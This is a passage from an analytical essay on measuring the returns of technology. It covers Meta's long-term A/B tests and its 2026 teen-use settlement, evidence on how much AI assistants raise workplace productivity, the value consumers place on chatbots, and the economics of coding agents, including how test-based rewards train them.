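The notification result comes from *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's analysts but gives no figures. Facebook sent some users only the notifications it expected them to value most. Usage fell, which would normally have ended the experiment. The analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they let the experiment run for a year.

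Short tests can get such cases wrong because a notification brings someone back today, while its effect on habits builds up slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting notifications immediately reduces visits by 1%, but people then grow more willing to open the app unprompted, which adds 0.05 percentage points every week. A two-week test would show a 0.9% loss, yet visits would recover by week 20 and be up 1.6% after a year. Running the two-week test on ten times as many people would measure the 0.9% loss more precisely but still miss the later gain.

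Instagram later avoided much of the trade-off. It had been sending notifications to the people most likely to click on them, many of whom would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead predicts how much difference a notification will make, much as an advertiser might estimate how many sales an ad adds. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

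Longer tests don't always favour the gentler product. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election experiment, time on the site fell by an average of 20% over three months. Twitter users who had been on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than others. A two-week test would have understated how much the ranking was worth to these companies.

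Advertising is another example. Since 2013, Meta has shown no ads to a randomly chosen group of people. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) uses this group to estimate that ads reduce the average person's daily use by 2 minutes on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. Showing 10% more ads would reduce time spent on Facebook by only about 0.9%. Meta can therefore learn from this long-running test that users will tolerate quite a lot more advertising before they leave.

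A platform can't run long tests of everything. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms, and that estimating the best weights for long-term retention would take many large, slow experiments. Long tests also miss any effect of the ranking on what people post, as the feed experiments on X and Facebook did. The larger limitation is that the tests in the table detected damage only because users eventually changed their behavior. If a teenager loses sleep every night but still comes back every day, even a test with a ten-year control group would miss the harm.

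### A bill for what the tests left out

Courts can make a company pay for harm that doesn't drive users away. In October 2023 a group of American states sued Meta over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on children and teenagers. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the states claimed that Meta had used its technology to entice and "ultimately ensnare" young people, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of a federal privacy law. Meta denied the allegations and settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial, without admitting liability. The judge entered the agreement as a court order the same day.

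Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) breaks this into up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus over $1 billion for Texas. Meta will owe about 70% of the total regardless, but the other 30%, or $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and pay matching amounts. PPC Land, working from the agreement itself, says that Snap must adopt the restrictions too.

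Meta must also change its products for users under 18 in the participating states:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent agrees to more. Messages don't count towards the limit, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes.
- The apps block them from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages and settings, again unless a parent lifts the restriction.
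- They can choose a non-personalised feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. Meta must remind them of this option every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off.
- Meta hides the number of likes by default.

Neither Meta's summary of the terms nor the California Attorney General's, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), includes any rule about what the personalised ranking should predict or reward. Under the settlement, Meta will regularly evaluate how often teenagers come across harmful experiences, and it must answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours and let an independent auditor check its compliance. But a team working on Reels could still choose models by viewing time, as long as the apps stop after two hours.

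Meta would probably have fought a rule about ranking. In a lawsuit it filed itself, its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes its feeds as the work of employees who write policies and design algorithms to curate posts, and quotes a Supreme Court opinion that treats such curation as expression. A time limit avoids the question of who may decide what a feed shows.

Once a teenager regularly reaches the two-hour limit, Meta gains nothing from a feed that would have held them for three hours, but it has as much incentive as before to get a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day to spend 80. Meta also has a new reason to offer teenagers videos longer than 22 minutes, though it may not suggest them when the limit takes effect.

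Default settings will probably matter more than optional ones. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Few teenagers are therefore likely to use the chronological feed, even with reminders, unless their parents choose it for them. Hiding like counts may not achieve much. An internal Instagram study found that it reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

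### Is $18 billion a price?

Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. The settlement's full $18 billion is 9% of that, or about 33 days of revenue. Spread over ten years, it comes to a little over three days a year. The attorney general of Florida, which did not join the settlement, called the sum "peanuts".

The settlement looks larger in the accounts for a single quarter. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is less than the $12.7 billion it is certain to pay, perhaps because money due in later years is worth less today. At 5% interest, ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $10 billion today. The charge is about four times the previous quarter's $2.4 billion legal charge, which, according to PPC Land, had already pushed Meta's operating margin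 down to 31%. At Meta's current size, a ranking improvement that raised advertising revenue by 1% would take more than four years to earn $10 billion, so the settlement outweighs the gains from many successful A/B tests.

A price influences a buyer's decisions when taking more costs more. Suppose Meta is considering a new model that would keep teenagers on Instagram for another ten minutes a day. The settlement payments will be the same whether or not it launches the model. If Meta were instead charged for each hour of teenagers' use, it could subtract the charge from the gain in advertising revenue and launch only the models that still increased its profit.

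The settlement may have some of this effect if Meta now expects more suits. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of cases from individuals and school districts continue. Meta's lawyers can presumably guess better than they could in 2023 what a feature that keeps children awake might cost the company, and Meta could consider that guess when deciding what to launch. The guess would be crude because the $18 billion was negotiated rather than based on an estimate of harm, and because it also covers the privacy claims and includes $459 million for older complaints about sharing users' data with third parties.

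The delay weakens the incentive further. A team that raises viewing time can see the result within weeks and take credit for it the same year. The states' case took 34 months from complaint to settlement, over design choices that were older still, and the last instalment is due in January 2035. Someone who was 14 when the states sued was nearly 17 when Meta agreed to a time limit. By then the people who made those choices might have changed jobs. A penalty this late can compensate the states, but it gives whoever is choosing the next model little reason to choose differently.

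### Where the other hours go

Meta objects to the limits on different grounds, saying that teenagers who can't use one app "simply move to another". It has called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same rules. If they did, that would cost Meta up to $5.3 billion more and tighten its own limit to one hour per app, but its rivals would also lose teenagers' time.

In an experiment, Goodman and colleagues paid a representative sample of users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phones. People who cut back on Instagram spent 29% of the freed time off their phones and the rest in other apps, with YouTube gaining the most. For Facebook, 39% of the freed time was spent off the phone. If teenagers behave the same way, an hour less on Instagram means about 17 more minutes off their phones and 43 more in other apps. Meta's claim about where the time goes is therefore mostly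 right, though an extra 17 minutes off the phone is a real change.

The researchers worked for Meta in an antitrust case where it helped the company to show that users switch easily between apps. Their experiment also paid people to cut down at times they chose, which may be a poor guide to what 15-year-olds do when Instagram closes at midnight, since some will go to sleep instead of opening TikTok. Time in another app is also not always as harmful as the time it replaces, because it may be spent on a game or a film.

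The student in the earlier example stayed on an app only because their friends were there. Under a limit on everyone, the friends reach their limit too, or the app closes for all of them at midnight, so the student misses much less by leaving. Paying individuals to cut down can't have this effect. Whether it outweighs the pull of TikTok depends on where the friends go next, which a study that limits a few scattered users can't show.

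## Assistants at work: gains that are hard to find in the accounts

Feed owners log everything their users do, but few employers have a comparable record of what their office staff produce. Customer support is an exception. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents for a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave many of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

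Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, or 0.30 more than the earlier average of 1.97. Less skilled agents improved by 30%, while the best agents hardly gained and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

Several features of this workplace made the gain measurable. The agents did much the same job, and each chat went to whoever was free, so one agent's customers were about as difficult as another's. The company already recorded how long chats took and whether they solved the problem, and it surveyed customers afterwards. Only two people ran the training sessions, so the rollout was slow, and agents still waiting for the assistant could serve as a comparison group. In the average team, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020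 to 70% by January 2021.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the gain from

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + γXᵢₜ + βAIᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where y is the number of problems that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term α covers how good that agent always was, δ covers anything that affects everyone in a given month (such as tax season), and X is the agent's time in the job. AI is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the gain. Without the terms for the agent and for experience, the estimate would be 24%, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already better than the rest. Managers decided who got it when, which is weaker than random assignment, but a pilot with about 25 randomly chosen agents gave similar results.

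Resolving 15% more problems per hour means resolving the same number in 13% fewer hours, a saving the company can find in its wage bill. This return is measurable and has nothing to do with engagement. The developer trained the assistant on past chats labelled with how long they took and whether they succeeded, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Customers presumably want quick, successful chats too, so training for these outcomes does them little harm. A possible long-term drawback, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, is that the best agents followed the suggestions more and more over time, so later versions may have fewer original answers to learn from.

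Even here, a company that tracks only average reply time can miss how AI affects some agents and their customers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with support agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and divides the agents into fifths. Agents in three of the five groups replied faster with AI. In another group, replies became about 9% slower, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

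### When nobody wants to be in the control group

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

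That figure describes tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' beliefs are of more lasting interest. They were experts who had just done the work themselves, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true gain was probably larger and calls these data "only very weak evidence" of its size.

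The study had trouble because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others were running several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

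Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to 1 hour and the other seven to 9.5 hours, a total saving of 30.5%. If the developer keeps the three out of the trial to avoid the risk of spending 30 hours on them without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. As the tools improve, developers have more reason to hold tasks back, and the estimate falls further below the true saving. Meta doesn't have this problem with Reels, because people in its control groups generally don't know they are in one.

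METR is considering other designs. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even fewer people would volunteer, and the comparison would be less precise. It could set the tasks itself, but these would be less like the developers' real work. Another option is to run shorter trials and pay more. In a separate survey in May, METR (2026) asked about the value of what people produced as well as their speed, because the two can differ. Someone who uses AI to write documentation they would otherwise have skipped may work much faster but add only a little value.

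### From tasks to payslips and sales

The best data on whole occupations come from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either earnings or hours. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits.

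This result about pay is precise, but the chatbots may still have been useful. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. If a quarter of that reached people's pay, earnings would rise by 0.75%, which the later version could not rule out. In the later version, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their recorded hours would not change either. The study couldn't test company output because its financial data on firms stopped in 2022.

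Humlum and Vestergaard used national records and found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations. One of these was customer support, where an assistant raised output by 15% at one company. Danish support staff may have had worse tools than that company's staff, or used them less. But the comparison suggests that output can rise without a measurable change in pay.

Surveys of executives come closer to measuring output. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of them, which makes impostors less likely than in a paid online survey. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives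 expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three.

An answer of "no effect" could well mean that nobody noticed an effect. If a firm's sales per employee normally change by 5% from year to year, its finance department could not detect a 1% gain from AI without a comparison group. So the answers are better evidence against large gains than against small ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 American finance executives around the end of 2025 to estimate how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied change in revenue per worker, which averaged 0.6% for 2025. But when the executives estimated the gain in output per worker directly, they put it at 2.1% in large firms and 1.7% in small ones.

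Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects gains that have yet to reach revenue. In all four sectors they studied, the gain executives reported for 2025 was close to the gain implied for 2026. However, the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match shows only that the executives expected revenue to catch up with their impressions. They may have overestimated the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

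### The national figures

National statistics draw on more data than any single firm has, but changes in them also have more possible explanations. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the customer-support study, argued that the gains had begun to appear. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his claims that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". He relied on revised figures showing about 403,000 fewer new jobs than first thought, and on economic growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that such data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could have produced the growth. It also noted that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

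Economists disagree about how much AI has raised national productivity. Alex Imas, who had previously found no sign of AI in the national figures, wrote in March in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the revised data showed signs of a gain. A few months later, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect on national productivity was still small, and that most of the recent improvement had causes that predate generative AI.

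冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), interviewed two economists on the question in July. Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019. That is less than 0.1 points a year over six and a half years, when growth averaged 2.1%. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD saw no AI miracle. Mihov calculated that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using labour and equipment more efficiently, and that efficiency was falling in 2026.

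In November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) still described the signs of a productivity gain as "debatable and not large". It estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures come from a single model of the economy and measure extra spending. They leave out any gains in workers' productivity from AI, so they can't show whether an AI office assistant is worth its price.

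Official statistics won't settle the matter soon. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, the American national accounts have no line for AI, so analysts have to estimate its contribution indirectly. In the paper's main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI came into wide use.

### Where a gain can go missing

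Suppose an assistant saves an employee an hour by drafting a report. The employee may just work less that afternoon. If the employee spends the hour improving the report, the client may get better advice for the same fee. If competing firms all save the hour, they may have to cut their fees, and the gain goes to their clients. In each case the assistant has been useful, but the firm's revenue per employee doesn't show it.

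Or a colleague may need 40 minutes to check the draft for mistakes. The author will still report saving an hour, although the firm has saved only 20 minutes. Here, by contrast, better accounting would make the gain look smaller, because the checking is extra work created by using AI. Such checking is common enough to matter. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in workplaces that promoted AI use, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% elsewhere. Reviewing AI output was one of the main types of new task.

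Gains can also arrive late, because firms may have to retrain staff and redesign jobs before a new technology raises productivity. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, illustrates it with a sketch based on a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the first year of AI, 5 of them stop making units and redesign the work instead. Output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5%. This understates what the firm produced, because the accounts record the wages of those 5 people but not the value of the new process. Two years later, all 100 workers are making units again, and the firm makes 108. Measured from the low point, productivity has risen by almost 14%, which overstates the true improvement of 8%.

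Humlum and Vestergaard say their Danish findings look like the bottom of such a curve, with widespread adoption, much effort on training and oversight, and no financial result yet. Furman gives a similar account of American firms, in which some have become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most have not yet used it much, and perhaps 10% have made substantial gains. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of the economy gains 10%, another 20% loses 3%, and the rest does not change, the total rises by only 0.4%.

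The J-curve is a reasonable explanation, but a technology that will never pay off looks the same in its early years. The customer-support study shows that a dip is not inevitable. Productivity there rose in the first month, grew a little more in the second and then stayed level. The assistant fitted into an existing job, so the company had little to reorganise.

### What people would take to give up a chatbot

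Much of the use of AI happens outside firms, often at no charge. If someone gets free help with a tax form, GDP doesn't rise. Economists call the benefit to the user consumer surplus, meaning the most that people would pay for something minus what they actually pay. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposed a way to estimate it for digital goods.

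The method is to offer people money to give something up. In the AI version, each person gets one offer, such as $20 to go without chatbots for a month, and accepts or declines it. Different people get different offers, so their answers show how many would accept at each price. The table shows this for people who use generative AI, calculated from Collis's figures.

| Offer to go without for a month | Share who would take the money |
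|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

The researchers estimate from these answers an average value of $98 a month, or $97 billion a year across 82.3 million American users. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson comparing this with the roughly $7 billion that four leading companies earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024. If both figures are right, the companies received about 7% of the combined total.

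Users vary widely in how much they value AI. About half would give it up for a month for $3, while one in eight would refuse $400. If each user's valuation is taken to be only the highest offer in the table that they would refuse, the average is about $75, and almost two thirds of it comes from the people who would refuse $400. The total therefore depends heavily on a small group, and on how the researchers treat people who would refuse even the highest offer. Some of these people may use AI to earn their living, in which case part of the "consumer" benefit is a gain at work that does not appear in company accounts.

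Later surveys found higher values. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Collis and three others, puts the annual benefit at $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. Between those dates, the average value rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the median from $3.40 to $11.40, while the number of users grew from 98 million to 115 million. (The estimate for 2024 seems to apply the same $98 from July 2025 to an earlier count of users.) Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that by July 2026 individual valuations had fallen slightly, but the total was growing because more people were using the tools.

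Like the student with the unwanted app, some people may demand a lot to give up a chatbot only because their classmates or competitors have one. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. So $172 billion is a rough figure and could be much too high. But even a quarter of it would far exceed the $7 billion in revenue, so it is fairly safe to say that users have received most of the value of consumer chatbots so far. A survey of a few thousand people can estimate that value, but the companies can't collect most of it, which is the main reason their revenue falls short.

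### Small gains or hidden ones?

The weak results at company level could mean that AI produces large gains which the accounts miss, or that the gains are small. Light use can explain a good part of these results, because even a large improvement in one task may barely affect a company's results if staff use AI for only a short time each week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If their staff did the same, and AI doubled their speed for those 1.5 hours, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The 3% that Danish workers reported is similar.

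A 3% saving is also small enough that checking the output or working at a slower pace could use it up, or ordinary changes in sales could hide it. Hidden gains of 15% or 20% across whole companies are much less plausible, because employers could turn gains that large into lower costs or more sales, and some executives would surely notice. On this evidence, the typical firm's gain up to the end of 2025 was probably real but small, and poor measurement made it harder to see. The tools have improved since, but most of these surveys are too old to show how much difference that has made.

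An insurer with 200 similar offices could run a better test by giving AI to 100 of them at random and comparing the two groups for two years. Assigning AI to whole offices would prevent employees from saving their hardest tasks for days when they have it. The insurer would need to count finished claims rather than revenue, include the hours staff spend checking the AI's work, and record mistakes discovered later. If output per hour rose in the offices with AI but revenue did not, there would be a gain that the ordinary accounts don't show. There would be little gain to find if neither rose.

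If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised their work around AI in 2024 should first fall behind similar firms that only bought subscriptions, and then overtake them. Researchers can check this without an experiment. If the reorganised firms are still not ahead after several years, delay will no longer be a good explanation for the missing gains.

### What employers buy without measuring

As the complaint about measurable returns would predict, the software company in the customer-support study ran a small randomised pilot and then gave the assistant to many more agents, as far as its budget allowed. Similarly, the executives who divided a hypothetical $100 favoured sales and marketing partly because the results are easy to measure.

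The spending plans that Baslandze and colleagues collected fit the complaint less well. Executives most often used AI for marketing and product development, but they also used it for planning, forecasting and reporting, where a better result is hard to value. Firms that had not invested in AI mainly cited immature technology, untrained staff, privacy concerns and uncertainty about what AI can do. That uncertainty may include doubts about the return, but difficulty in measuring the return was not among the main reasons.

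This may be because the sums are small. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. For an employee who costs $60,000 a year, $357 pays for itself if output rises by 0.6%. A firm with 100 staff could not detect a change that small, but it can easily afford to risk the money. Small firms are also much less able than large ones to run an experiment, yet they planned to spend more per employee. If buying depended on measurement, one would expect large firms to spend more. This isn't a clean test, because small firms may pay higher prices for the same software.

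Among the surveyed firms, those that gave high priority to developing products with AI had implied productivity growth about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than those that did not. The difference was about the same for firms that prioritised reaching and serving customers. Firms that prioritised cutting labour costs, the most measurable aim because the savings show up directly in the payroll, had no clear advantage. These findings rest on what executives reported about their own firms.

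Measuring returns may matter more as firms spend more on AI. About 30% of large firms expected to spend over $1 million on AI in 2026, and a finance director is more likely to ask for proof of a return on that than on a few subscriptions. A good test would be whether departments in these firms that log their output, such as customer support, get larger AI budgets than departments that expect the same benefit but can't demonstrate it.

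## Coding agents: a measurable return that is not engagement

Programming is one kind of office work that has already earned AI companies a great deal of money. A coding agent takes an instruction from a programmer, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. Neither product needs an audience, so their success is the best evidence against the second link in the complaint, that engagement and advertising have the most measurable returns.

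*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That $15.6 billion increase exceeds the rise in Meta's quarterly advertising revenue over the same year, which was about $13 billion. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf as revenue. Those sales made up about 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The partners would have to keep roughly a third of them for Meta's increase to be larger.

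Anthropic has never sold an ad. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found only two sources of income in the company's IPO prospectus: metered usage and subscriptions. Metered usage brought in 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) ("After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). The prospectus is more than 300 pages long but gives no count of daily or monthly users. Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users as a marketing expense. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT.

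OpenAI has the larger audience but lower revenue, at $10 billion for the third quarter. Finance chief Sarah Friar, cited in 杨 (2026), *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, said that businesses and consumers each supplied half, with business revenue doubling in three months and consumer revenue growing by 20%. These figures imply that businesses paid about $2.5 billion in the previous quarter and consumers about $4.2 billion, so businesses accounted for roughly three quarters of the growth. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentions aggressive price cuts.

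None of these figures isolates coding. PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion in the first half of the year, but Anthropic was growing too fast for that to show much about coding's share of its revenue. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives the company's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) as $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, so $2.5 billion is 28% of the first number and 5% of the second. The Claude Code figure also leaves out coding tools that other firms build on Anthropic's models.

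Spending per user is more informative. In the third quarter, employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each person on Anthropic's main business plan who didn't use Claude Code, and about 20 times as much for each of the top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan. Coding is very likely a large part of what businesses pay for, though nobody outside the AI companies can say how large.

Under metered billing, a seller earns more when an agent takes a roundabout route, because the seller is paid by the amount of text the model reads and writes. A feed similarly earns more from a longer visit, but the agent's customer gets a bill. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its newer model did customers' tasks for about 40% less than the one before. At that saving, customers must give the model two thirds more tasks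 before Anthropic's revenue from them recovers. A company would be unlikely to advertise this unless buyers were watching the cost.

### Eight attempts at one repair

Coding also differs from a feed in how a developer can train for it. The developer can use a verifiable reward, a score that an automatic check computes with no person judging the result. If the task is to repair a shop's website that sometimes charges tax twice, the check can test whether the repaired site charges it only once.

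1. The developer gives the model the code and a description of the fault, and prepares tests, such as whether a $100 order with 20% tax comes to $120.
2. The model writes eight repairs. They differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random.
3. A program runs the tests on every repair. Two pass and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make the two successful repairs more likely and the other six less likely.

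In one common method, the size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing repair gets an A of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The software then changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

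where p is the probability that the model gave to an attempt, and ∇ log p is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. The positive values pull the model towards what it did in the two good repairs, and the negative ones push it away from the six bad ones. Nobody has to show it a correct repair.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will get a mix of passes and failures in about 90% of groups of eight. At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups are mixed. Checkable tasks are therefore not enough on their own, because developers also need a steady supply of tasks that are hard for the current model but that it sometimes solves.

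The feedback is still far better than in other cases. Meta needs millions of people to detect a 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions, and then learns only that one version of the whole system beat another. A test run shows the developer which individual attempts worked, usually within minutes and without involving customers.

Mark Zuckerberg gave much the same explanation on Meta's July 2026 call, when an analyst asked about consumers' use of AI. He described coding as "an inherently digital and closed loop activity" and so, in some ways, easier to train on. But he first gave another reason, that programmers are technical customers who will put in the work to get an agent working. So here too, ease of deployment is an alternative explanation to measurability.

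AI companies also have reason to train on code because they write a lot of it themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, the core of the business plan. A company with that plan would want an excellent coding agent even if it never sold one.

### Can the buyer see the return?

An automatic test measures whether a program works, not whether it was worth paying for. Often one of these can be measured when the other cannot.

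| Use of AI | Can the developer score an output automatically? | Can the payer see the financial return? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a feed | Yes, from clicks and viewing time | Yes, to a large extent |
| Choosing ads | Yes, from recorded conversions | The platform can, but the advertiser often can't |
| Customer support | Partly, from resolved chats | Yes, in hours per resolved problem |
| Drafting reports | Hardly | Rarely |
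| Coding | Yes, where good tests exist | Sometimes |

The return on some software jobs is easy to measure. If a contractor quotes $2 million to rewrite a company's old records system in a new programming language, and the company's own staff do it with agents for $500,000 including wages, the company saves $1.5 million. If the agents add a feature to a product, the feature's value depends on whether customers want it, which the company may not know for a year.

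For everyday use, the buyer faces the measurement problem described in the first section. A heavy Claude Code user costs up to $1,500 a month (20 times $75), or $18,000 a year. For an engineer who costs $200,000, that pays for itself if the engineer's output is worth 9% more. Even if the standard deviation of output across engineers were only half the mean, detecting a 9% gain would take about 500 engineers in each group. A large firm has enough staff for such a test, but METR's trials showed that developers have become reluctant to join the group without AI. The firm would also need a trustworthy measure of an engineer's output, and counting finished changes would reward splitting one job into five.

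Companies have often bought AI without first working out how to measure its returns. In June, a consultant told Axios for *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is second-hand, but it suggests that nobody was matching the spending to returns at the time. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, found that companies were already struggling to show what AI cost them in total, let alone what it was worth. Even Meta, which measures its own apps precisely, listed bills for other companies' AI models among the main reasons its expenses grew, and gave no figure for what it got in return.

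Anthropic's net revenue retention, which excludes individual subscribers, was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that the customers it covers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. These buyers had time to see what the tools did and had cheaper alternatives, so most of them presumably found the tools valuable. Some may well have also been trying to keep up with competitors.

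 A firm that sees its rivals buying coding agents has a reason to buy them too, whether or not anyone has measured the benefit.

Coding is much stronger evidence against the second link in the complaint than for the first. It shows that a large AI business can grow without engagement. But most buyers seem to have relied on their engineers' judgment, so it doesn't show that they were following measured returns.

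### When making is cheaper than checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on the cost of checking work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Each task in their theory has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the cost of having AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the cost of having a person confirm that the result is right. Human time and the delay before mistakes show up limit how far it can fall. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and they expect it to widen.

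The two costs divide work into four zones:

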